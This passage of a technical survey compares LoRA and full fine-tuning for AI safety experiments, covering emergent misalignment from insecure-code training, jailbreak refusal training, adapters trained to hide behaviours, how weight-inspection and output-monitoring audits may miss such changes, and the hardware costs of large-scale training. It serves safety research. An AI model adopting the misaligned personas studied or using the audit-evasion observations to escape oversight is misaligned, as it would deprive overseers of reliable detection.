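Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a small adapter can't easily learn insecure coding as a separate habit, so training strengthens a harmful persona that the model already has. With more trainable parameters, they argue, the model can learn the habit separately. The evidence for this second claim is weak. The rate of insecure code in the model's answers was 10.8% after full fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 9.7% after full fine-tuning on secure code. The average security scores differed somewhat more, at 32.0 and 37.2 respectively.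 Full fine-tuning may therefore have produced little misalignment partly because it taught little of the habit.

The comparison across ranks doesn't completely isolate the effect of rank either. Drake and Eberstadt used rank-stabilized LoRA, which multiplies the adapter's output by α/√r instead of α/r. Unless α grows with the square root of the rank, this multiplier changes with rank too. If α stayed fixed, the multiplier at rank 64 would be an eighth of that at rank 1.

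Up to at least rank 64, the memory figures don't support Drake and Eberstadt's claim that raising the rank is probably too expensive for the largest models. The adapter at that rank adds 8.6 GB to 64 GB of frozen weights. Drake and Eberstadt also found that presenting the insecure code during training as part of a legitimate security exercise, which costs almost nothing, cut misaligned answers under rank-32 LoRA from 4.75% to zero in the instruct model. This agrees with Betley and colleagues' result for code that the user had asked for.

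Full fine-tuning did not prevent misalignment when the training data were openly harmful. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 22.1% of the instruct model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% after good medical advice. The rate was similar at 7B, at 24%. Averaged across the base and instruct models, it was 13.9% after training on risky financial advice and 6.4% after training on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Drake and Eberstadt did not train a LoRA on the medical data, so their results don't allow a comparison of the two methods on that data. They also cite work by Wang and colleagues in which full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o. The advantage of full fine-tuning may be limited to subtly harmful data on certain models.

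### Is the training method really the cause?

The learning rate was 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. In other work, LoRA did best at about ten times the full fine-tuning rate, which would be 0.0002 here. Rank-stabilized scaling partly compensates for LoRA's low rate. At rank 32 with α = 64, it multiplies the LoRA update by 64/√32 = 11.3, while ordinary LoRA would multiply it by 64/32 = 2. Early in training, while the matrix B is still close to zero, this has roughly the effect of a learning rate 5.7 times higher.

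A low learning rate for LoRA is unlikely to have created the misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of performance on the training task. A badly chosen learning rate for full fine-tuning would be a bigger problem, because it could hide an effect. Drake and Eberstadt checked for this with learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005 and with one to three passes over the data. Misaligned answers never exceeded 1.6% of coherent prose answers.

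They did not run the same grid for LoRA. A LoRA trained at a higher learning rate might learn the coding habit better and behave more like the fully fine-tuned model, or it might become even more misaligned. Nine more LoRA runs would settle much of this, and they would cost less than $100 even at $4 for each pass over the data.

Another possible explanation is that models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which leaves fewer prose answers that could be misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt tested this on a fully fine-tuned Coder model. Asking it to reason step by step raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%, but at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned. Misalignment also fell in the rank experiment when only prose answers were counted.

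The size of the weight changes might also matter, since full fine-tuning can change the weights more than LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty that kept the weights close to their starting values, and misalignment stayed at or below 1.12%. This control is weak because even the mildest penalty cut the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%, so the penalized models had barely learned the task.

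The main comparison has four seeds per condition, and every fully fine-tuned model had a misaligned-answer rate near zero. The rank ladder and most of the experiments testing the explanation have one seed. One LoRA run gave a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, so a team that had trained only that model would probably have found no effect. Judging errors also matter at such low rates. The judge disagreed with GPT-4o on 2.2% of 678 answers, which is not much smaller than the effect. The same judge scored both methods, though, so its errors would have to favour one of them to explain the gap.

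Nearly all the evidence comes from one model family. On Google's Gemma 2 27B, Drake and Eberstadt found that 1.7% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.5% after training on secure code, a difference that just misses conventional statistical significance (p = 0.055). The controls make it likely that the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning affects misalignment from insecure code on Qwen2.5-32B, but they don't show that LoRA is riskier in general.

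### Refusal training, where LoRA did as well or better

Research on making models safer suggests that LoRA has fewer drawbacks. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained models to keep refusing harmful requests even when an attacker suppresses part of the refusal mechanism. Their method finds a direction in the activations that the model needs in order to refuse, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. Repeating this ten times gives the model several independent ways to refuse.

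On Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, full fine-tuning and rank-128 LoRA, which trains about 5% as many parameters, produced attack success rates and general-task accuracy within about 0.6 percentage points of each other. LoRA caused fewer needless refusals. Gemma complied with 94.4% of harmless requests after LoRA and 86.1% after full fine-tuning.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found a larger advantage for LoRA. They trained models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. For full fine-tuning they also tried adding 12,000 ordinary examples to preserve general ability. Each cell below gives the percentage of successful attacks on the WildJailbreak test, followed by the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test:

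| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 / 54.5 | 40.1 / 70.4 | 56.7 / 56.8 |
| Full, refusals only | 0.1 / 9.3 | 0.1 / 67.2 | 0.0 / 6.3 |
| Full, with ordinary examples | 15.3 / 63.4 | 16.3 / 68.8 | 29.4 / 55.5 |
| LoRA, refusals only | 0.5 / 53.5 | 7.8 / 69.5 | 7.2 / 53.4 |

Full fine-tuning on refusals alone stopped nearly every attack but left two of the models unfit for ordinary use. Their MMLU scores fell far below the 25% expected from random guessing, and Mou and colleagues found that such models often refused harmless instructions. LoRA stopped most attacks with little loss of general knowledge. A gentler full fine-tuning run might have had a similar result, so the differences in the table may partly reflect how hard each method trained the model. LoRA's advantage also depended on the training objective. With DPO on refusal data alone,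 29.4% of attacks still succeeded against Qwen trained with LoRA, compared with 16.0% after full fine-tuning.

LoRA can still damage a model's safety unintentionally. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, tested 235 models fine-tuned on harmless conversations, each using LoRA or one of three other methods that train few parameters. LoRA was among the safer of the four, but the training could shift how models handled harmful requests, and the effect depended strongly on the base model. An experiment that trains an adapter on harmful data therefore needs a matching adapter trained on harmless data, like Drake and Eberstadt's secure-code control.

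### Intruder dimensions and small weight changes

Two models can give similar answers and still differ in their weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weights using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along the direction v, multiplies that by the singular value σ, and produces output along the direction u. The parts with the largest σ have the most influence. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the output directions u before and after training. They call a direction in the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine with every original direction is below a chosen threshold, which means it is a new direction rather than a slightly rotated old one.

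Llama 2 7B models trained with LoRA at ranks up to at least 256 had intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions of their weight matrices. Fully fine-tuned models and a LoRA model at rank 2,048 had almost none. Higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions, and so did keeping α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank.

These directions do some harm. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the strongest one in each matrix of a Llama model trained on mathematics with rank-256 LoRA, accuracy on the new task fell by only 0.1%, but a third of the damage to the model's original language modelling disappeared. LoRA usually does less of this damage than full fine-tuning, which fits Mou and colleagues' results, but it did more at high learning rates. In a smaller model trained on six tasks in a row, LoRA also lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning, and intruder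 dimensions accumulated with each task.

An interpretability tool may detect traces of the adapter rather than the behaviour. AuditBench's rank-64 adapters are well within the range where Shuttleworth and colleagues saw intruder dimensions, and each finished model combines two adapters. A tool that looks for unusual new directions might do well on these models but fail on a fully fine-tuned one. Matched adapters trained on harmless data also help here, because they should have intruder dimensions without the hidden behaviour.

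For anyone who can see only a model's outputs, LoRA may make changes harder to notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a test that detects changes to a commercially hosted model from the probabilities it gives for a single output token. The test could detect one step of full fine-tuning, but LoRA was hard to detect with any of the methods they tried. They attribute this to much smaller weight changes. On a 0.5B Qwen model, the distance between the old and new weights was:

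| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

These ratios probably overstate the difference in a normal experiment. Chauvin and colleagues used the same very low learning rate, 0.000001, for both methods, and put rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices only. They also updated the models in bfloat16, where rounding can erase small changes. LoRA's B matrix starts at zero, so LoRA changes the model very little in its first steps, and the ratio shrinks as training continues. In Drake and Eberstadt's longer runs, full fine-tuning shifted the activations only about 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA did.

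A detection study that uses only adapters may therefore overestimate how well tools that inspect the weights work, because intruder dimensions stand out, and underestimate tools that monitor the outputs, because the overall change is small. Including one fully fine-tuned model would be a useful check, and it would be cheap at AuditBench's scale.

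## Updating every weight of a 405-billion-parameter model: Tülu 3

A fully fine-tuned counterpart to AuditBench's adapters would need two servers of eight H100s, and the same experiment on a 405B model would need eleven such servers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, has trained a model of that size and published the commands it used. *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) announced Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 made by updating every weight of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 256 GPUs across 32 servers.

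### What Ai2 ran

The starting point was a base model, which had learned only to continue text. Ai2 turned it into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Ai2's *Tulu3 Reproduction* gives near-exact launch commands for most of these runs. Together with the announcement, they show how many GPUs each stage used:

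| Stage | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| DPO | 8 | 64 | 256 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 | 44 | 256 |

During reinforcement learning on the 405B model, 16 GPUs generated answers and the other 240 trained the model. The published command assigns only 232 to training, which leaves one server unaccounted for. In each iteration, generation took about 550 seconds, copying the new weights to the generating GPUs took 25, and training took 1,500. If these steps ran one after another, an iteration took 35 minutes and 148 GPU-hours, or about $440. The command sets a total of 400,000 answers at 1,856 per iteration, which would take 216 iterations and cost $95,000. Ai2 ran out of computing time before finishing, and the model's mathematics score had not levelled off by then.

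The cost also limited hyperparameter tuning. Ai2 followed the rule that larger models need lower learning rates, but the published DPO and reinforcement learning commands use the same rates for the 405B model as for the 70B model. A safety researcher who found no effect at this size would have trouble ruling out a badly chosen learning rate as the cause.

### Sharding with ZeRO

The 405B model's 16-bit weights alone take 810 GB, but one server of H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory. A single server therefore can't generate text with the model in that format, and Ai2 used two servers for the copy that generated text.

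Ordinary data parallelism does not help, because every GPU holds the whole model. The GPUs process different texts and then average their gradients so that all copies make the same update. ZeRO, the method that Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced, still gives each GPU different texts but removes the duplicate copies in three stages. Stage 1 splits the optimizer state across the GPUs, stage 2 also splits the gradients, and stage 3 also splits the weights. For P parameters on N GPUs, each GPU holds:

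stage 1: 4P + 12P/N bytes

stage 2: 2P + 14P/N bytes

stage 3: 16P/N bytes

| GB per GPU, before activations | 70B on 16 GPUs | 70B on 32 GPUs | 405B on 256 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1,120 | 1,120 | 6,480 |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 333 | 306 | 1,639 |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 201 | 171 | 832 |
| ZeRO stage 3 | 70 | 35 | 25 |

Only stage 3 fits on an 80 GB card, and Ai2 used it for both model sizes. The PyTorch training library offers the same scheme under the name fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP).

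In stage 3, no GPU permanently holds a complete layer, so the GPUs assemble each layer when they need it. Before the forward pass reaches a layer, every GPU sends its slice to the others (an all-gather). Each GPU then computes the layer on its own texts and discards the slices it received. The GPUs gather the layer again for the backward pass. Finally, they add up their gradients, and each keeps only the part that matches its slice (a reduce-scatter). A layer of Llama 405B takes about 6 GB in 16 bits, so the temporary copies fit in GPU memory.

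Moving a small experiment to more GPUs can change its result, because sharding raises the minimum batch size. Each GPU works on at least one text, so the smallest batch on 256 GPUs is 256 texts, which is the size Ai2 used for DPO. At that batch size, Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure-code examples would give only 23 updates per pass, compared with 750 at AuditBench's batch size of 8.

A run needs fewer servers if each GPU has more memory. *FlashNext-RL*, an October 2026 study of reinforcement learning, used servers with eight Nvidia B200s. Each GPU has 179 GiB (about 192 GB), so each server has 1,538 GB. One server could hold the 1,120 GB of a 70B run, and a 405B run would need five servers.

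### Tensor and pipeline parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication across GPUs. Each GPU permanently holds part of every weight matrix and computes part of every layer's output, and the GPUs then combine their results. This lets several GPUs work on the same text, which also allows smaller batches. Ai2 used tensor parallelism on the 16 GPUs that generated text, each of which held 51 GB of weights.

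The GPUs exchange activations instead of weights, usually twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. For a 2,048-token text, each exchange in Llama 405B involves 67 MB, and the model's 126 layers require about 500 exchanges. The amounts are modest, but the next multiplication can't start until the exchange finishes. Engineers therefore prefer to keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where the links are fastest.

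Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or each server, a block of consecutive layers. Only the activations at the boundary between two blocks have to travel, 67 MB for the same text in each direction. This suits slow links, but the later blocks have nothing to do until the first text reaches them, and the early blocks run out of work at the end. With p blocks and m small batches passing through in sequence, the idle share of the time is:

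(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With eight blocks, the GPUs are idle 47% of the time if there are eight small batches and 10% of the time if there are 64. Using 64 also means fewer weight updates for a given amount of data.

Large runs often combine the methods. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes another family of assistants, built partly on the same Llama models by the open-model developer Nous Research. The team used FSDP alone for the 14B model and added tensor parallelism for the 70B and 405B models.

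### Links between servers

Stage 3 moves the full weights twice and the full gradients once for every batch. For a 405B model, each server receives about 3 × 810 = 2,430 GB per batch. The servers in *FlashNext-RL* have eight links of 400 gigabits per second, or 400 GB per second in total, so the transfers would take about 6 seconds at full speed. With one text of 2,048 tokens per GPU, the computation takes about 13 seconds on H100s at 40% utilization. The software can fetch the next layer while the GPU computes the current one, so most of the transfer time need not add to the run time.

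On a slower network, the transfers would hold up training. The Italian supercomputer Leonardo provides 200 gigabits per second between any two servers, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026). At that speed, the same transfers would take 97 seconds, and the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting. Eleven separately rented servers with ordinary internet connections have enough memory for a 405B run, but training on them would be impractical.

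One remedy is to exchange data among fewer GPUs. *SS-HSDP* (2026) describes a system that splits weights and gradients over groups of 32 GPUs and splits only the optimizer state over all of them. With this system, a 405B model on 256 GPUs would need 51 GB per GPU for weights and gradients and 19 GB for optimizer state. The total of 70 GB barely fits on an H100, but each layer's weights would travel among four servers instead of 32. The Leonardo experiment trained an 8B model on 512 GPUs by combining sharding with federated learning, in which groups of GPUs trained separately and merged their models every 8 steps.

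The number of exchanges also makes large runs fragile. On a 30-billion-parameter model split over 16 processors, *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) counts 1,087 all-gathers and 531 reduce-scatters in a single step. Every GPU in the group has to take part in each exchange, so one slow or failed GPU stalls them all, and an hour's stall on 256 GPUs costs $768. Ai2 occasionally ran into timeouts in NCCL, Nvidia's library for these exchanges, and staff had to watch the run and intervene. Ai2's command for 405B reinforcement learning switches off NCCL's monitoring to avoid these timeouts. On the 70B model, generation crashed when split over eight GPUs, for reasons the team could not explain, so they used four.

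### Offloading to ordinary memory

CPU offloading moves the optimizer state to the server's ordinary memory, which takes 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter off the GPUs. For a 70B model, that leaves 280 GB, or 35 GB per GPU on a single H100 server. The other 840 GB would fit in the 2 TB of ordinary memory that each server in *FlashNext-RL* has. A 405B model would need at least three such servers instead of eleven. *FlashNext-RL*'s set-up also keeps 32-bit gradients in ordinary memory, and the 2021 survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* describes moving activations there too.

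Offloading slows training. After each batch for a 70B model, the GPUs send out 140 GB of gradients and receive 140 GB of new weights, which takes less than a second over eight connections of about 50 GB per second each. The Adam update takes longer, about 4 seconds at an assumed 400 GB per second, because the CPU must read and rewrite 840 GB. A batch of 128 texts of 500 tokens takes 8.5 seconds to compute on eight H100s at 40% utilization, so offloading would lengthen each step by more than half. Larger batches spread the delay over more text. For a small experiment, a slow run on one server is often the better choice when the researcher can't get two.

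Ai2 used an offloading configuration for DPO on the 70B model but not on the 405B. The script it used for both models computes the original model's likelihoods in advance and stores them, so the frozen copy that DPO normally needs doesn't take up GPU memory during training.

### Checkpoints

To resume after a failure, a run needs a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the 32-bit weights and Adam's two averages. At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint takes 840 GB for a 70B model and 4.9 TB for a 405B model, while the finished 16-bit weights take 140 GB and 810 GB. Ai2's command for supervised fine-tuning at 70B keeps up to 20 checkpoints, which could take 17 TB if each held the full optimizer state. At 10 GB per second, writing one 405B checkpoint takes 8 minutes, during which 256 waiting GPUs cost about $100.

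Saving checkpoints infrequently risks losing training progress. The reinforcement learning command saves one every 25 iterations, and the released 405B model is the last checkpoint that Ai2 saved before its computing time ran out. Ai2 could have lost up to 24 later iterations, or about $10,600 of computing time.

Researchers could also study how each training stage changes refusals or honesty by comparing existing 405B models, without training any themselves. Ai2's Hugging Face page, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*, lists the versions after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO alongside the final one.

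### What supervised fine-tuning costs at 70B and 405B

Take a dataset of one million conversations averaging 500 tokens, seen twice, as in Ai2's supervised fine-tuning commands. That makes one billion training tokens:

70B: 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

405B: 6 × 405 billion × 1 billion = 2.43 × 10²¹ operations

At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 396 trillion of these operations per second. The 70B run would take 295 GPU-hours and cost $880, and the 405B run would take 1,710 GPU-hours and cost $5,100.

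Hermes 4 provides a check on the 40%. Teknium and colleagues trained each model on 56 billion tokens with 192 B200s and reported the hours. A B200 can in theory perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives these estimates:

| Model | Estimate at 40% | Reported B200-hours | Actual utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,450 | 4,454 | 13% |
| 70B | 7,260 | 12,864 | 23% |
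| 405B | 42,000 | 71,616 | 23% |

So assuming 40% utilization is too optimistic for multi-server runs, by a factor of about 1.7 at these sizes. The 405B run used all 192 GPUs for 15.5 days. At the implied B200 price of $9.52 an hour that EconoTimes reported in November 2026, it would cost $682,000 today, and the 70B run would cost $122,000. On H100s at $3 an hour and the same utilization, the runs would cost less, $489,000 and $88,000, because the B200 is 3.2 times as expensive but only 2.3 times as fast on paper.

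Tülu 3's reinforcement learning was less efficient still. If all 1,856 answers reached the 1,024-token limit and prompts were 200 tokens long, the four training passes set in the command processed 9 million tokens per iteration, which requires 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. In 1,500 seconds, 240 H100s could in theory have performed 3.6 × 10²⁰, so utilization was about 6%, or lower if the answers were shorter. Each GPU processed one text at a time, which left little computation to overlap with the transfer of 810 GB of weights.

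| Utilization | 70B, one billion tokens | 405B, one billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, the usual assumption | $880 | $5,100 |
| 23%, as in Hermes 4 | $1,540 | $8,900 |
| 6%, as in Tülu 3's reinforcement learning | $5,900 | $34,100 |

The middle row is the best guess for a competent team using tested software. On the minimum hardware of 16 and 88 GPUs, each run would take about a day and a half.

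### What safety researchers have done instead

None of the safety experiments described so far fully fine-tuned an open-weight model of 70B or more. Wang and colleagues, whom Drake and Eberstadt cite, came closest by fully fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, but OpenAI has not disclosed that model's size or released its weights. The developers of Tülu 3 405B and Hermes 4 did update every weight, but they were building general assistants.

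Safety researchers without this hardware have trained adapters (AuditBench), used a smaller model (Drake and Eberstadt), or replaced reinforcement learning with DPO (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues).

Ai2's experience gives some support for adapters. The team notes in *open instruct*, its training code, that LoRA essentially matched full fine-tuning for most purposes but sometimes did worse on long, complex answers. They got the best results with high ranks such as 256. This evidence is about model performance and doesn't cover the misalignment that Drake and Eberstadt measured.

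Fully fine-tuning a 70B model on the 20 million tokens of one AuditBench document set would cost about $31 in GPU time at Hermes 4's utilization, and a 405B model would cost about $180, so GPU time is a poor explanation for the lack of full fine-tuning at 70B. It is harder to get two servers with fast links for a 70B model, or eleven for a 405B model, at the same time, and to find someone who can keep them running together. Training a 70B model on one B200 server, or on one H100 server with offloading, requires no links between servers and is the most practical way to add a fully fine-tuned control to an adapter study.

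Llama 405B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. Most of the newer large open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, such as the one in *FlashNext-RL*, which has 512 experts in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model with 405 billion parameters that used only 20 billion of them per token would still fill eleven H100 servers, but its operation count and ideal training bill would be a twentieth of Llama's.

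## One 8-billion-parameter model trained by PPO, DPO and SimPO

Memory use depends on the training method as well as the size of the model, because some methods need several models in memory at once. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used DPO instead of reinforcement learning partly to avoid such complications. Two studies of Meta's Llama 3 8B help show what that choice saves and what it might change. Both used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer according to GPT-4. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the model separately with DPO and PPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, and Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared DPO with several alternatives in *SimPO*.

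### PPO: four models

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic method for reinforcement learning from human preferences. A preliminary stage turns the preferences into a reward model, which is a copy of the language model that outputs a single score r for an answer. For a better answer y₊ and a worse answer y₋, this stage minimizes:

−log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the better answer's score rises relative to the worse one's.

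The model being improved, called the policy, then writes its own answers. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π₀(y) the probability under the reference, a frozen copy of the policy from before PPO. Training tries to maximize the average of:

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The β term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model. Without it, the policy could get high scores with text that the reference model would not have produced.

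A value model predicts, at each token, how well the answer will turn out. The advantage A is the difference between the result and that prediction. PPO then maximizes, for each token:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer. Ai2's original *Tulu 3* paper (2024) sets ε to 0.2. Once a good token has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't improve the training objective, which limits how far one batch can move the policy.

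Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, list these four models as the minimum for standard PPO. If all four are the same size, they need:

policy 16 + value model 16 + reference 2 + reward model 2 = 36 bytes per parameter

For an 8B model that is 288 GB. Four H100s could hold it with 8 GB to spare on each, but this count excludes the memory needed for activations and text generation. When Llama 3 8B generates text, its KV cache, which holds intermediate results, takes about 0.13 MB per token. A batch of 224 answers, the size Ai2 used for its 8B model, would take 59 GB if each reached 2,000 tokens including the prompt. That is more than the four GPUs have to spare, so a full server of eight is the realistic choice.

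### DPO and KTO: two models

DPO comes from a mathematical shortcut. The best possible policy for PPO's penalized objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting this reward into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

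−log σ(β log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − β log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)))

DPO uses the policy as its own reward model and needs no value model or newly generated text. Training requires only the policy and the reference model, which together take 18 bytes per parameter, or 144 GB.

KTO, which AuditBench used to stop models confessing, works with single answers labelled good or bad. Let s = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and let z be β times the policy's average drift from the reference. The losses are:

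good answer: −λ₊ σ(s − z)

bad answer: −λ₋ σ(z − s)

The constants λ₊ and λ₋ set the weights of good and bad answers. Meng and colleagues print a plus sign before the bad-answer term, which would make bad answers more likely. KTO's unpaired data are easier to collect than pairs, but KTO still needs the reference model, so it takes the same 144 GB as DPO.

### SimPO and ORPO: one model

SimPO removes the reference and divides each answer's log probability by its length |y| in tokens:

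−log σ((β/|y₊|) log π(y₊) − (β/|y₋|) log π(y₋) − γ)

In SimPO, the better answer's score has to exceed the worse one's by a margin γ. Meng and colleagues found that the model produced long, repetitive text when the score was not divided by the answer's length.

ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term. Let p(y) be the answer's probability per token, averaged geometrically, and let odds(y) = p(y)/(1 − p(y)). The loss is:

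−log p(y₊) − λ log σ(log odds(y₊) − log odds(y₋))

The first part teaches the model to imitate the better answer, so ORPO can start from a base model without a separate supervised stage. SimPO and ORPO both need 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB, the same as ordinary full fine-tuning.

### Shrinking the difference

Storing the reference probabilities in advance, as Ai2 did, brings DPO down to 16 bytes per parameter. For UltraFeedback, the stored probabilities take less than a megabyte. Ai2 also ran the better and worse answers through the model separately instead of together, which reduces activation memory. The training losses were nearly identical to those of the usual method. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO implemented this way can use as little memory as SimPO, though they said in 2024 that it was not standard practice.

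PPO uses more models than DPO or SimPO, so there are more ways to reduce its memory use. A program that checks answers can replace the reward model, as in Ai2's training on mathematics. The reward and value models can be smaller than the policy. The policy and value model can also share weights, as *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes. GRPO, the method in the next case, has no value model.

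LoRA saves the most memory. Santacroce and colleagues noted that a policy with its adapter switched off is the reference model, and that a value model with its adapter switched off is the reward model. They then trained one base model both to write text and to score it, so a single frozen copy, with one adapter for the policy and another for the value model, can serve as the policy, reference, value and reward models.

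| Set-up for an 8B model | Memory before activations and generation |
|---|---|
| PPO, four models of equal size | 288 GB |
| PPO, a program instead of the reward model | 272 GB |
| PPO, 1B reward and value models | 162 GB |
| PPO, policy and value model sharing weights | 160 GB |
| DPO or KTO, reference in memory | 144 GB |
| DPO, reference probabilities computed in advance | 128 GB |
| SimPO or ORPO | 128 GB |
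| PPO, one frozen base and two rank-16 adapters | 17.3 GB |
| DPO or SimPO, one rank-16 adapter | 16.7 GB |

With adapters, the choice of objective hardly affects the memory for weights and optimizer state. Sharing an adapter between models can hurt the result, though. On Llama 7B, Santacroce and colleagues' version with a shared base model won 55.5% of comparisons, but only 46.5% when the policy and value model also shared one adapter. Ordinary PPO with LoRA won 50.7%, and supervised fine-tuning won 48.6%.

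### Measured memory and time

When Meng and colleagues ran DPO and SimPO on eight H100s, SimPO used about 10% less memory per GPU and took about 20% less time. Both figures are close to the calculated savings from dropping the reference model, which are 2 of 18 bytes per parameter (11%) and 2 of 8 operations per parameter per token (25%). If each prompt and answer together average 500 tokens, one pass over UltraFeedback at 40% utilization takes 2.7 GPU-hours ($8) with DPO and 2.1 GPU-hours ($6) with SimPO.

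For PPO, the measurements come from Santacroce and colleagues' LoRA runs on 80 GB A100s, an older Nvidia GPU:

| Llama 7B, per GPU | PPO with LoRA | Shared base |
|---|---|---|
| Model memory | 53.2 GB | 15.9 GB |
| Total memory | 68.0 GB | 71.1 GB |
| Batch size | 1 | 4 |
| Seconds per answer | 18.75 | 6.47 |

Using the freed memory for larger batches made training almost three times as fast. PPO with full fine-tuning was never run because of its cost, so the 220 GB figure for it is an estimate.

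Generating and scoring answers took 92% of the time in the ordinary LoRA run. Operation counts are a poor guide to PPO's cost because a model generates one token at a time, which leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle. For each parameter, PPO needs about 20 operations per answer token: 2 to generate it, 6 for the other models and the value prediction, and 12 to train the policy and value model. DPO needs 16 for a pair of equally long answers.

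Published estimates of how much more PPO costs than DPO vary widely. Ai2 reports about 28 hours on two servers for PPO and 4 hours on one for DPO. At eight GPUs per server, that is 448 GPU-hours ($1,340) for PPO and 32 ($96) for DPO, a factor of 14. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, puts PPO at 4 to 8 times the training cost of DPO. *TUR-DPO* (2026) gives a factor of only 1.4, with 67 A100-hours for PPO and 48 for DPO to reach the same win rate. Those hours are doubtful, because the paper's carbon estimates for both methods are twice what the hours imply. A factor of 4 to 14 is safer for budgeting. The reward model is an additional cost, and Ai2's final 8B reward model took 72 GPU-hours, or $216.

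### Does PPO produce a better model?

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO did slightly better than DPO. Llama 3 8B averaged 61.3 on their benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning, 64.1 after DPO and 64.9 after PPO. Their table shows PPO ahead, although they write in one sentence that DPO did better. A 70B reward model raised PPO's average by 0.9 points, to 65.8. PPO with that reward model would take 412 GB if the value model stayed at 8B, which is a lot of extra hardware for a small gain.

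Their broader comparison used PPO and DPO to train a 13B model on the same five labelled datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, gaining 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but losing 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, since DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

The gap was much larger in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). A 34B model solved 15.2% of competitive programming problems after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which had taught it to write meaningless code. But PPO also needed careful tuning. On a set of introductory problems, baseline PPO cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. Ai2 did little tuning, and its PPO models scored slightly below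 its DPO models.

For general chat ability, DPO is usually the better use of a small budget. The case for PPO is stronger when a program can check the answers or when the preference data are unlike what the model writes.

### Safety results that depend on the objective

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on preferences that put safety ahead of helpfulness. After PPO, 99.5% of its answers were safe, but after DPO only 55.4% were. Someone who had tried only DPO might have concluded that the preference data barely worked.

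Their explanation is that DPO's loss does not constrain answers outside the dataset. Suppose a model chooses among three answers, and the only labelled preference is for A over B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever B has zero probability, even if A has 10% and the unlabelled answer C has 90%. Under PPO, the policy would sample C during training, and the drift penalty would push the policy back toward the reference model if that model never gave C. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) likewise argues that the two objectives are equivalent only under an implicit assumption.

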